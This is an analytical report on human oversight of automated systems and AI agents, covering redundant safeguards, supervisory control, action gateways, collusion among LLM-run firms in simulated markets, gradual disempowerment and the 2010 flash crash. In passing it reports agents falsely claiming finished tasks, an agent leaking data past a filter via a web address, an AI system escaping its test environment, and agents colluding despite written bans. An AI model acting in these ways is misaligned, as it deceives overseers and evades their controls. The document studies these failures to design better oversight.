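The 99.9% figure assumes that the overseers fail independently. Suppose instead that all three rely on the same phone network for alerts. Each still fails 10% of the time, but a fifth of those failures (2% of all cases) come from outages that silence every phone at once. This is a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several safeguards.

| Who must act | Stops that succeed if overseers fail independently | Stops that succeed with the shared fault |
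|---|---|---|
| A single overseer | 90% | 90% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| All three | 72.9% | 75.9% |

When any one of the three overseers can act, the chance of a missed stop rises from 0.1% to about 2%. Adding more overseers on the same network could not bring it below 2%, so each one helps less than the one before. Requiring all three to agree works slightly better than before, because more of the failures now coincide, but it is still worse than having one overseer.

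Engineers have underestimated shared faults many times. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines in volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean. According to Downer, the aviation industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket broke up after its guidance computer and an identical backup shut down milliseconds apart, because neither could handle a number that was too large. Safeguards can also fail together because the same people maintain them. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff had checked all three engines and refitted the oil lines on each without the rings that prevent leaks.

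One response is to build the duplicates differently, or to have them measure different things. Aircraft, for example, sometimes measure altitude using pressure, radar and satellite signals. Downer reports experiments in which varied designs were safer than identical ones, but less safe than they would have been if their failures were independent, partly because engineers with similar training tend to solve a problem in similar ways and all the designs face the same environment. If the retailer had a second copy of the agent's own model check the agent's orders, it would have much the same problem as the builders of Ariane 5.

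Unlike spare parts, people also adjust to one another. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites could increase the danger. A new guard may introduce a fault that affects the whole force, guards may leave the work to their colleagues, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security force. Faults that affected the whole force made it less secure, and shirking made that effect worse. Overconfidence alone did not make adding guards backfire, but it left the force more exposed to these faults.

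In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) thinks the point applies to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short mathematical paper, similarly shows that free-riding can make a more redundant system less reliable.

In the earlier example, one careful overseer stops the agent 90% of the time. Three overseers who can each act alone do worse only if each acts less than about 54% of the time. Busy people who all assume that somebody else is watching might well fall that low, but it is a large drop from 90%.

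Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled agencies that have their own policy preferences and choose how hard to work. Having several agencies can help a political superior whose aims differ from theirs. It helps less if even one agency's aims are close to hers, and several agencies can achieve less than one if they rely on one another's efforts. She may not need a second agency if she can credibly threaten to take the task away from the first. The same reasoning suggests that the retailer should spend less on a second monitor if it can easily replace the first.

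Safeguards can also cause accidents. Charles Perrow, the sociologist whose work Rohde uses, argued that the space shuttle's many backups made it mysterious even to its designers. Sagan found that false signals from safety devices and backups in the American missile-warning system had nearly started nuclear wars. Downer illustrates the trade-off with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster on a flight is about 2.8%, mostly from explosions. With four, the risk of losing every engine without an explosion almost disappears. But twice as many engines can explode, so the chance of disaster rises to about 3.9%.

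Whether a new overseer resembles an extra engine depends on what it can do. A program that can only pause the retailer's agent does limited damage when it fails, perhaps a night without orders, but one that can cancel orders and place replacements could leave the shops without stock or overfill the warehouse with milk.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, replied that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He divided related failures into those in which one failure sets off another and those in which a common outside cause produces both. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Separating the parts can stop a failure from spreading, as when engineers encase engines to contain broken blades, but it does not protect them from an ash cloud that surrounds them all.

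### When overseers give contradictory orders

When duplicated safeguards disagree, something has to decide between them, and often it is a person with very little time. Downer points out that engineers cannot back up this arbiter in the same way, because the backup would need an arbiter of its own.

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, according to the official report (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). Each aircraft had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and issues a spoken command to climb or descend. TCAS operates separately from air traffic controllers, so it provides a second safeguard if they make a mistake.

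The Tupolev's crew received a TCAS command to climb and an order from the Swiss controller to descend within seconds of each other. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), they did not answer the controller at first. Fourteen seconds later he repeated the order, and they acknowledged it and descended. The Boeing's crew was also descending, as its own TCAS had commanded. Eight seconds before the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, the Tupolev's TCAS was still commanding a faster climb.

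Both safeguards produced an order in time. Without the controller's order, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Without TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would probably have passed underneath it. The calculation for three overseers leaves out the danger of conflicting orders because it treats every intervention as a stop, and orders to stop, unlike orders to steer, cannot contradict each other.

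In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticise both Perrow's theory and the rival school that studies unusually reliable organisations. They argue, among other things, that researchers confuse reliability with safety. The difference mattered at Überlingen, where TCAS issued the commands it was designed to issue and the aircraft still collided.

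The investigators found that international rules on how pilots should respond to these warnings were ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently, as FlightGlobal reported in *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. But the ambiguous rules were only part of the cause. The investigators directed most of their criticism at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, which accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

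According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, published on a website for pilots, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets international aviation rules, has since directed crews to follow the onboard warning when it conflicts with the controller's instructions. Pilots in the United States were already doing so.

This case supports Frimpong's diagnosis more than it supports a general suspicion of extra layers. The danger came from two authorities with no settled order between them, and the remedy was an additional rule that kept both safeguards. Controllers still direct traffic when no warning sounds, and pilots know whom to obey when one does. However, a controller can no longer correct a mistaken warning once it has sounded. The retailer faces the same choice about its monitoring program and its compliance officer. If both can only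 pause the agent, the retailer needs an order of precedence only for deciding when the agent may start again. Power grids and cloud services have the same difficulty with many more controllers.

### Rules and the people who apply them

One rule is enough to settle who prevails, but organisations under pressure tend to acquire many, and somebody has to apply them. In a 2024 article in the *American Political Science Review*, Xavier Fernández-i-Marín, Christoph Knill and colleagues studied social and environmental policy in 21 OECD countries over more than forty years. They concluded that democratic governments produce more policies than their administrations can effectively carry out, and they call the difference the burden-capacity gap. The gap is smaller where policymakers take part in implementation and where implementers can easily report their concerns back to them.

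This is the best evidence for Frimpong's claim that paperwork grows faster than the capacity to handle it. It does not show that adding rules reduces a government's control, since a hundred half-enforced rules may still achieve more than ten fully enforced ones. The finding about feedback also suggests a remedy other than having fewer rules. If the retailer's committee included someone who dealt with the agent's orders every morning, it would find out sooner which of its rules nobody had time to apply.

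In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues used data on public-private partnerships in China to study how overlap between agencies affects contractors' compliance costs. They found that the burden rises with overlap, though not linearly. The study doesn't measure control, however, and a system that imposes higher costs on contractors might also control them better.

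Carcelli's *Bureaucratic Structure and Compliance with International Agreements* is more closely related to control. She argues that when a state has several distinct bureaucracies, some of its officials are insulated from pressure to comply with an international agreement, which she examines using a 2001 OECD agreement on foreign aid. The equivalent at the retailer would be a regional office that the committee's policy had never reached, with its own agent and its own approvals.

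## The argument that people can govern through limits set in advance

In the arguments about delay and divided authority, people try to correct a system while it runs. Defenders of limits set in advance think people should do most of the work of control before and after the system acts. Machines enforce the limits at machine speed, so people can work at their own pace.

For the retailer's agent, the cycle might go like this:

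1. The committee specifies the goal. The shops should not run out of staples, and the retailer should be able to lose any one supplier without emptying its shelves.
2. It bounds what the agent may do. Engineers program in a list of permitted suppliers, a ceiling on each order, a cap on each night's spending and a rule that no supplier gets more than 30% of orders.
3. The agent acts. Nobody approves its orders, but a separate program checks each one against the limits before it goes out, and wakes the night manager in circumstances that the committee has named.
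4. People inspect the results. A buyer reads a summary every morning, and the committee looks at the pattern over the quarter.
5. The committee revises the goal, the limits or both, and engineers change the software to match.

Enforced caps are the strongest answer to the argument about delay. A deviation that doubles every hour leaves people only a few hours to catch it, but it stops growing when it reaches a cap. If each order is limited to £2,000 and all 320 of the agent's actions in a night are orders at that limit, it could spend £640,000 before anyone wakes up. With a nightly cap of £50,000, it can't spend more than that, however fast its error grows. The committee then has to meet only often enough to keep up with changes in its goals and in the business.

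This works only if the committee caps the right quantity. Neither the order ceiling nor the nightly cap prevents the drift towards one supplier. The 30% rule does, but someone has to think of it in advance.

### Supervisory control

The engineer Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea machines, called this kind of arrangement supervisory control. As Baum and colleagues describe his theory, the supervisor of an automated process plans the task, teaches it to the computer, monitors the computer as it works, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result.

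Automation makes monitoring the least effective of these jobs. The more closely a supervisor watches, the less she gains from having automated the work. People are also bad at watching for long periods, because their attention drifts and they get used to anomalies. Baum and colleagues conclude that effective supervision shifts to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

Sheridan had physical systems in mind, where it is usually clear whether the machine has done its job. In 1954 the management writer Peter Drucker recommended something similar for people, with managers setting goals and constraints, leaving subordinates to do the work, and assessing the results. But a subordinate shares a great deal of background with her manager, who can also ask whether she understands why something matters. A human buyer would probably know without being told that the retailer does not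 want to depend on one firm. Baum and colleagues argue that people cannot count on an AI agent to pick up such things, so the instructions have to spell them out.

Employees also know that a shortcut today may cost them their job later. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that an AI agent has no such stake. His main example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the job to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic, but either change would hide the fault the scientists needed to see. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk her reputation.

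DeBardeleben therefore wants institutions to limit an agent's authority, keep its actions reviewable and reversible, and never let the process that proposes an action be the only one that approves it. How strict these controls should be depends on what the agent can change and how hard the change is to undo. An agent that can alter a simulation and submit it to a supercomputer needs many more limits than a program that only summarises logs.

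### Meaningful human control

The main philosophical defence of this approach came from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and several governments wanted "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but nobody had explained in detail what that meant. Some legal scholars insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Another scholar thought that careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures was enough.

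Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, reject the idea that a person has control simply by being "in the loop". She might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. She might influence some parts of the process but not the ones that matter most, or she might misunderstand what the system can do. They borrow instead from philosophers who think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes, provided that they have enough rational control over them. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

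- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

A system tracks a reason if a change in the reason would change its behavior. Suppose the committee decides to stop buying from firms that pollute rivers, but nobody edits the list of permitted suppliers. The agent breaks no rule, but it keeps placing the same orders, so it fails to track the committee's reasons. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system. An unsupervised agent could satisfy both, and a weapon could fail both if its operator presses the button by reflex.

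The account left open whose reasons count, and which ones. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system must track the reasons that actually count for or against an action, not just whatever motivates the person in charge. If the purchasing director wanted the agent to favour his brother-in-law's dairy, doing so would not be enough to put the agent under meaningful human control.

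Tracing has more to do with responsibility than with control as this report uses the word. If the agent's orders ruined the retailer, tracing would identify a committee chair who had to explain them, but she might have had no way to stop them. Tracking is directly relevant to the intention gap but much harder to check, because it requires knowing what the agent would have done if people had wanted something else. The retailer could test this by changing a rule and seeing whether the orders change.

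### Anticipatory oversight of AI agents

Baum and colleagues apply these ideas to AI agents and call this approach anticipatory oversight. In their main example, an agent handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. She cannot usefully approve every action, but she would miss much of what she cares about if she read only summary figures.

Over a week the agent turns down several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, when other people have already filled the diary, so most of the refusals go to students she has a duty to supervise. This pattern isn't visible in any single refusal.

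Baum and colleagues call the specification a person writes beforehand a normative agenda. It contains rules, the purposes of the work, the considerations the agent should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and the triggers for handing a matter back to that person, such as uncertainty, high stakes or signs of drift. To make the agent follow the agenda, developers can train the model to respond to it, build limits into how the agent makes decisions, and enforce other limits in the surrounding software.

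When the researcher inspects the week's refusals, she finds that she holds a commitment to her students that she never wrote down, and adds it to the agenda. Each round should make the agenda more explicit. The rounds happen at different intervals. The agent might flag one action before taking it, while the researcher reviews its work at the end of the day, looks for patterns every few weeks, and rewrites the agenda when her job changes. The retailer could check its total spending every morning and reconsider its goals once a quarter.

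For this to work, the software has to meet three conditions:

- It must be able to represent the agenda as reasons that can conflict and have exceptions. A flat list of rules is not enough.
- It must keep records that the person responsible can actually read. A million machine-readable justifications would not do.
- It must put revisions into effect before the next inspection. If the committee's changes take engineers six weeks and it reviews the agent monthly, it will be judging orders placed under the old rules.

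The cycle can fail in four ways, and someone must answer for each. If the researcher writes a poor agenda or never reads the records, she is at fault. If the software cannot represent the agenda, or the agent does not follow it, the provider must answer. Baum and colleagues add that the researcher must also account for harm that was nobody's fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to guard against that kind of harm. Injured people therefore know whom to ask for an explanation, but this does not prevent the harm.

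They concede that agendas and inspection records can become theatre, much as Frimpong warns about ethics panels. Their conditions would make the pretence easier to detect but would not prevent it. They limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents, which excludes cases where an institution is in charge or several people share the oversight. It therefore does not cover the retailer's committee or most of the organisations that worry Frimpong.

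Baum and colleagues' most important concession is that they think current systems probably do not meet their conditions. They cite a study in which researchers attacked live agents and recorded eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished. A manager who relied on such reports would be misled about what the agents had done. Baum and colleagues think organisations should put off high-risk uses until systems meet the conditions. On those uses, the defenders of advance limits are closer to the sceptics than their starting point suggests.

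### Enforcement outside the model

McCann (2026) argues in *The Two Boundaries* that enforcement has to sit outside the AI model. Every system that acts on the world has one boundary around what it can do and another around what its governance covers. Where the two differ, some abilities have no rule and some rules apply to abilities the system lacks. In his example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its emails for sensitive information. The agent puts confidential data into a web address and opens it in the browser, which nobody checks.

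McCann proposes that the agent's code should have no direct power to act and should only produce requests, such as "place this order". A single gateway would check each request and carry it out or refuse. The two boundaries would then be the same, because the agent could act only through the gateway. The retailer's separate checking program works this way, provided the agent cannot place orders without it.

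McCann contrasts this with the usual practice of adding another filter or monitor after each problem, where "each additional layer costs more and catches less." He attributes this to empirical observation but gives no data. Part of the claim follows from arithmetic. If 1,000 violations reach a series of filters that each catch 90% of what reaches them, the first catches 900, the second 90 and the third 9. Each filter catches fewer than the one before but still cuts the remaining violations tenfold, leaving 100, then 10, then 1. The third filter might be worth buying if one of the nine violations it catches could bankrupt the company. The calculation also gives no reason for a later filter to cost more than an earlier one. McCann accepts that several imperfect layers can be safe enough for many uses.

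He measured the delay his own gateway adds. In 50 trials on one type of computer, the median action took 0.23 milliseconds with the checks and 0.24 without. That suggests a gateway can be fast, but he did not compare it with a stack of filters.

McCann also calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the pathways an agent can use, the chance that at least one of 100 actions escapes it is 63%. For the retailer's 320 actions a night, it would be 96%. Both figures are correct only if each action independently has a 1% chance of escaping. The retailer's agent does the same few things all night, so the monitor probably either covers nearly all of its actions or misses a whole category of them. An action that escapes monitoring is also usually harmless.

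### What Rice's theorem shows

McCann's strongest claim is that governing an agent by judging its behaviour is mathematically impossible in general. He relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it would ever order from a banned supplier. Suppose one could. If someone adds a final line that orders from a banned supplier to a program that places no orders, the new program breaks the rule exactly when the original one finishes running. The checker could therefore tell whether any such program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

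So a checker cannot be right about every program, but it can stop every violation by approving only the programs it can prove safe. It would also block many harmless programs. McCann allows for this when he writes that approximate checks produce missed violations, false alarms "or both". He also accepts that checks can become decidable if developers restrict the language in which the agent's programs are written.

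Rice's theorem is also about predicting what a program will do. The retailer's gateway makes no such prediction, because it only looks up a finished order's supplier in a list. McCann defends his own design the same way. The theorem is therefore a good reason to check actions at a gateway rather than judge an agent by analysing its code, but it does not show that a filter at the gateway must fail. Such a filter may still struggle to decide whether a message is harmful, but that is because "harmful" is vague and attackers are inventive.

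A gateway that covers everything can also let a violation through. In the example of the confidential web address, McCann's design would send the browser's requests through the gateway too. But if the gateway checks only whether the agent has permission to browse, it allows the request and the data leaks. Blocking the leak would require a stricter rule, such as a short list of allowed websites, which would make the browser much less useful. McCann acknowledges that his design enforces whatever policy it is given, including a bad one. He also says that developers would have to rebuild most existing agent software to add the design.

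A gateway also has to withstand the system it contains. OpenAI had relied on a closed test environment before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but the system escaped through an unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. On DeBardeleben's reading, the system kept pursuing the objective OpenAI had given it, but the limit around it failed.

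### An experiment with simulated firms

A limit can be a sentence in the agent's instructions or a rule that a separate program enforces. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared the two in simulated markets where AI agents ran competing firms. These were Cournot markets, in which firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Each market had two firms and two products.

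The replication targeted an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, in which firms could earn more by colluding. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total output, and each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the cheaper product differing between firms. If each firm pursues its own interest, customers get about 73 units of each product at a price of about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only its lower-cost product, customers get 60 units of each at a price of 70, and each firm earns 1,800. Lin and colleagues found that AI agents drifted into such a division without being told to collude and without communicating directly.

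Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. They ran each pair 15 times under each of three regimes, or 90 runs per regime:

- In the ungoverned regime, the agents simply tried to maximise profit.
- In the "constitutional" regime, their prompts also contained a written ban on collusion and market division.
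- In the "institutional" regime, a program watched the market and penalised signs of collusion.

The program in the institutional regime used fixed thresholds and no AI model. It checked for firms that changed output in step, showed little variation over several rounds, specialised in one product or dominated a market. Penalties rose from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, and then to suspension from the market. Firms that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits that reduced their fines. The program never altered a firm's decisions, but it reported the agents' standing to them each round.

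The researchers scored every run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion) by comparing specialisation and concentration with the levels competition would produce.

| Result over 90 runs | Ungoverned | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
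| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and the pair of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more under it, scoring 3.60 with the ban and 2.93 without. Enforced penalties lowered the average score for all six pairs. In a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that people should expect this, because a capable agent may treat written instructions as optional when they conflict with its goal. They want designers to make compliance benefit the agent.

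Collusion stops being profitable when the chance of a penalty times its size at least equals the gain. In the earlier study, a firm gains about 356 a round by dividing the market. A fine of 35% of its 1,800 profit would take 630, so the chance of a fine would have to be at least 56%. If the fine took the whole profit, a chance of about 20% would be enough.

The program imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, which looks more like constant policing than deterrence. The collusion score is also a flawed measure because it consists of specialisation and concentration, the same two things the program penalised. A firm that learned to avoid the detector would score well even if customers gained nothing. Profits fell by 16%, which suggests more competition, but the fines account for part of the fall. The researchers had also tuned the penalties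 in trial runs of the same market, although they collected new runs for the final results.

Even so, the experiment weakens one of Rohde's premises. He argues that harm comes from sequences of individually defensible decisions. Dividing a market is that kind of harm, because no single production decision amounts to collusion. Yet a rule that people wrote beforehand detected it from several rounds taken together, without anyone stepping in. The rule worked because the researchers knew what they were looking for.

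### Situations that nobody foresaw

Rohde's objection that rules written in advance miss unanticipated cases is a serious one, but its strength depends on the kind of rule. A list of suppliers that the retailer's agent must avoid would let it buy from a fraudulent firm founded last week, whereas a list of suppliers it may use would block that firm. A list of permitted actions blocks all unforeseen actions, including good ones. If floods close the only approved dairy on a Friday night, the agent cannot buy milk elsewhere until someone adds a supplier.

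Permitted actions with unforeseen effects are harder to limit in advance. In another of Baum and colleagues' examples, the researcher's agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen correspondents. Each has a plausible reason to see it, but sending it to all of them spreads confidential work more widely than she would have allowed. A weekly cap on how many times the agent may forward a document would have limited the spread. Caps on totals are useful because they work even when nobody has predicted the cause of the problem.

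Baum and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a complete specification. They rely on triggers that hand unusual cases to a person, and on later revision. A trigger works only if the software detects that a case is unusual, and dangerous cases may look routine. Revision helps only if people survive the first mistake. A retailer that depends too heavily on one dairy for a quarter can recover and write a better rule. Where the first mistake could be irreversible and nobody can describe it beforehand, the only good answer for defenders of limits set in advance is to withhold the permission or not deploy the system.

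### Keeping a system within bounds but losing direction

The other main objection would apply even if every limit worked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that incremental improvements in AI can weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, in a process they call gradual disempowerment. People influence these systems partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people to function. An army that needs soldiers, for example, has to worry about whether they will obey. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence shrink. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, stresses that this could happen without hostile AI systems or any single transformative advance.

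The retailer's human buyers once acted as an unofficial check, because they could question a foolish policy, delay carrying it out or warn a supplier they had known for years. When the agent replaces them, the committee keeps all its formal powers and the agent obeys every limit. But after a few years, nobody at the retailer knows the suppliers well enough to judge what the policy should say, and the committee approves whatever revisions the software recommends.

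Defenders can reply that people set direction when they specify and revise the limits, so a committee that still does both still sets direction. That is true only if the committee could realistically choose otherwise. If every rival also uses agents, a retailer that went back to human buyers might not be able to match their prices. Its committee could still vote to switch the agent off, but that would mean closing shops. No limit on the retailer's own agent can change this, because the pressure comes from other firms. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention would take international coordination and comprehensive regulation, among other things, which is far more than any one deployer can arrange.

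*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that disempowerment scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people might keep enough of the work to keep their influence. The objection mostly concerns how far disempowerment would go, since existing AI systems can already replace a retailer's experienced buyers. A more basic weakness is that the disempowerment claim is about whole societies over many years, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for more research and data. Disempowerment is a serious possibility that nobody has yet measured, and evidence that limits had held would not refute it.

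### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that people cannot approve every action, and both want some checks to work at machine speed. They disagree about four matters that evidence could help to settle:

- Do pre-set limits hold under pressure? Stock exchanges have relied for decades on limits such as trading halts, and their record includes days when prices moved faster than anyone expected.
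- Can people step in while a system is running? Advance limits pass the difficult cases to a person, who must notice the alarm, understand it and have the power to act.
- Do several controllers cooperate? Baum and colleagues assume one person in charge, whereas many companies share the work of keeping a power grid's frequency steady.
- Does any of this apply to AI agents? Prices and frequencies are single numbers with agreed limits. An agent's task often has no such number, and a capable agent may find a way around its limits that a generator would not.

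## Automated markets: do limits set in advance hold?

US stock exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts in 1988, a year after the crash of October 1987, and have revised the rules several times after bad trading days. Most orders now come from programs that act in fractions of a second, so markets are a good place to see whether limits set in advance hold when prices move faster than people can follow.

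### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered, mostly within about half an hour. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the CFTC, which oversees futures, and the SEC, which oversees shares.

The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

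The 9% rule, a limit set in advance, makes sense when heavy trading means many buyers. But that afternoon, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) describes as "hot potato" trading. This raised the volume without adding buyers, and the program was set to sell faster as volume rose. A minimum price would have stopped the selling, but the fund company had not set one.

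Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts. Over the same 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors selling for longer-term reasons sold about 80,000 contracts in total, while those buying for longer-term reasons bought only about 50,000, leaving 30,000 for others to absorb. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every trade to show that the middlemen, high-frequency traders and other short-term dealers, never held more than 6,000 contracts combined. Other firms bought E-minis and sold the equivalent shares at the same time, which carried the fall into the stock market.

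Kirilenko and colleagues also found that, as prices fell, the high-frequency traders' programs traded much as they had on the three previous days, and the market still crashed.

By 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-mini had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's number. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), called Stop Logic, paused trading for five seconds. Many investors leave stop orders, instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If the waiting stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

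Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and prices steadied. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had been before the drop. The fund company's program kept selling until 2:51 as prices rose, so the pause worked without stopping the selling that had originally caused the drop.

This is a strong case for limits set in advance. The fall was self-reinforcing, as Rohde expects harmful sequences to be, and no manager could have understood it and intervened within seconds. A rule that people had written beforehand paused trading instead. But buyers might have returned even without the pause, and nobody can test this. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that members of an advisory committee to the regulators thought Stop Logic had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after a big news event. In 2010 traders had little news to digest, and the problem was mostly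 a brief gap in the orders.

### Separate limits on separate exchanges

The E-mini trades on one platform, so one pause stopped all trading in it. US shares trade on many exchanges and private venues, and in 2010 each had its own way of handling a sudden fall.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) briefly slowed trading in a share when its price moved too far, to give new buyers time to arrive. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* points out that no other exchange did this. The slowdowns might have calmed the market if everyone had traded on the NYSE, but by 2010 sellers could send their orders elsewhere, often to places with fewer buyers. US rules normally require an exchange to respect a better price on another exchange, but it may declare "self-help" and ignore an exchange that responds too slowly. Slides the SEC (2010) presented later that month list both self-help declarations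 and a rise in NYSE slowdowns among the afternoon's events. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, blamed "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" for making matters worse.

The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published twelve days after the crash, treated the clash between exchanges as a hypothesis. According to The Economist's summary, the final report found that the crisis in individual shares began inside trading firms. Many dealers had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved past certain thresholds. A pause protected the firm that used it, but when many firms paused at once, hardly any buyers were left.

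Sell orders then met almost no bids. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many came from ordinary investors, whose stop orders had turned into sales at any price. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. People can therefore sometimes undo what an automated system has done, if they keep records and have authority over both parties. But the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, so someone who sold at half that price got nothing back.

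Limits set in advance had different results in the futures market and the stock market on the same afternoon. Each firm's limits and the NYSE's slowdowns worked as intended, but no rule covered all the places where the same share traded. Control was fragmented, though not quite by the mechanisms Frimpong describes, since the cause was not too many committees. The firms and exchanges had written their limits separately, each as if the others would keep trading.

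### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

In June 2010 the SEC approved the first reform, a rule that stopped trading in a share on every US exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. It began as a six-month trial for companies in the S&P 500. Because the rule reacted to trades that had already happened, one mistaken trade at an absurd price could halt trading in a healthy share.

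In April 2013 exchanges began to replace it with price bands, under a plan called limit up-limit down. If a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes, the band runs 5% either side, from $95 to $105, and no exchange may carry out a trade outside it. If sellers' best offer falls to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on every exchange, then reopens trading with an auction. The band follows the average, so a share can still lose half its value in a day, but not in a few seconds. Smaller companies had a band of 10%, and at first the bands were twice as wide just after the market opened and just before it closed.

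The design had its first severe test on Monday, 24 August 2015, after a sell-off that began in China. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that before the market opened, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 was more than 5% below Friday's close. E-mini futures had fallen to their own 5% limit and could not trade lower, so traders could no longer use them to judge how much lower the market might open.

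The worst trouble was in exchange-traded funds. Such a fund owns a basket of shares, and people trade the fund itself like a share. Dealers keep its price in line with the basket. When the fund costs less than the basket, they buy the fund, sell the shares it holds, and keep the difference. To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth and be able to trade them.

That morning many of them could not. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that safeguards against a catastrophic sell-off kept nearly half of the shares that the funds held from trading at the NYSE's opening. If 45 of a fund's 100 holdings have no price yet, a dealer must guess their value, so he either offers much less than the fund is probably worth or stays away. Fund prices fell so fast that they hit the new bands, and exchanges paused trading 1,278 times. The TRADE's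 *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all of the halts to 327 exchange-traded products, but a speaker at an SEC committee put the share at more than 80%, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*.

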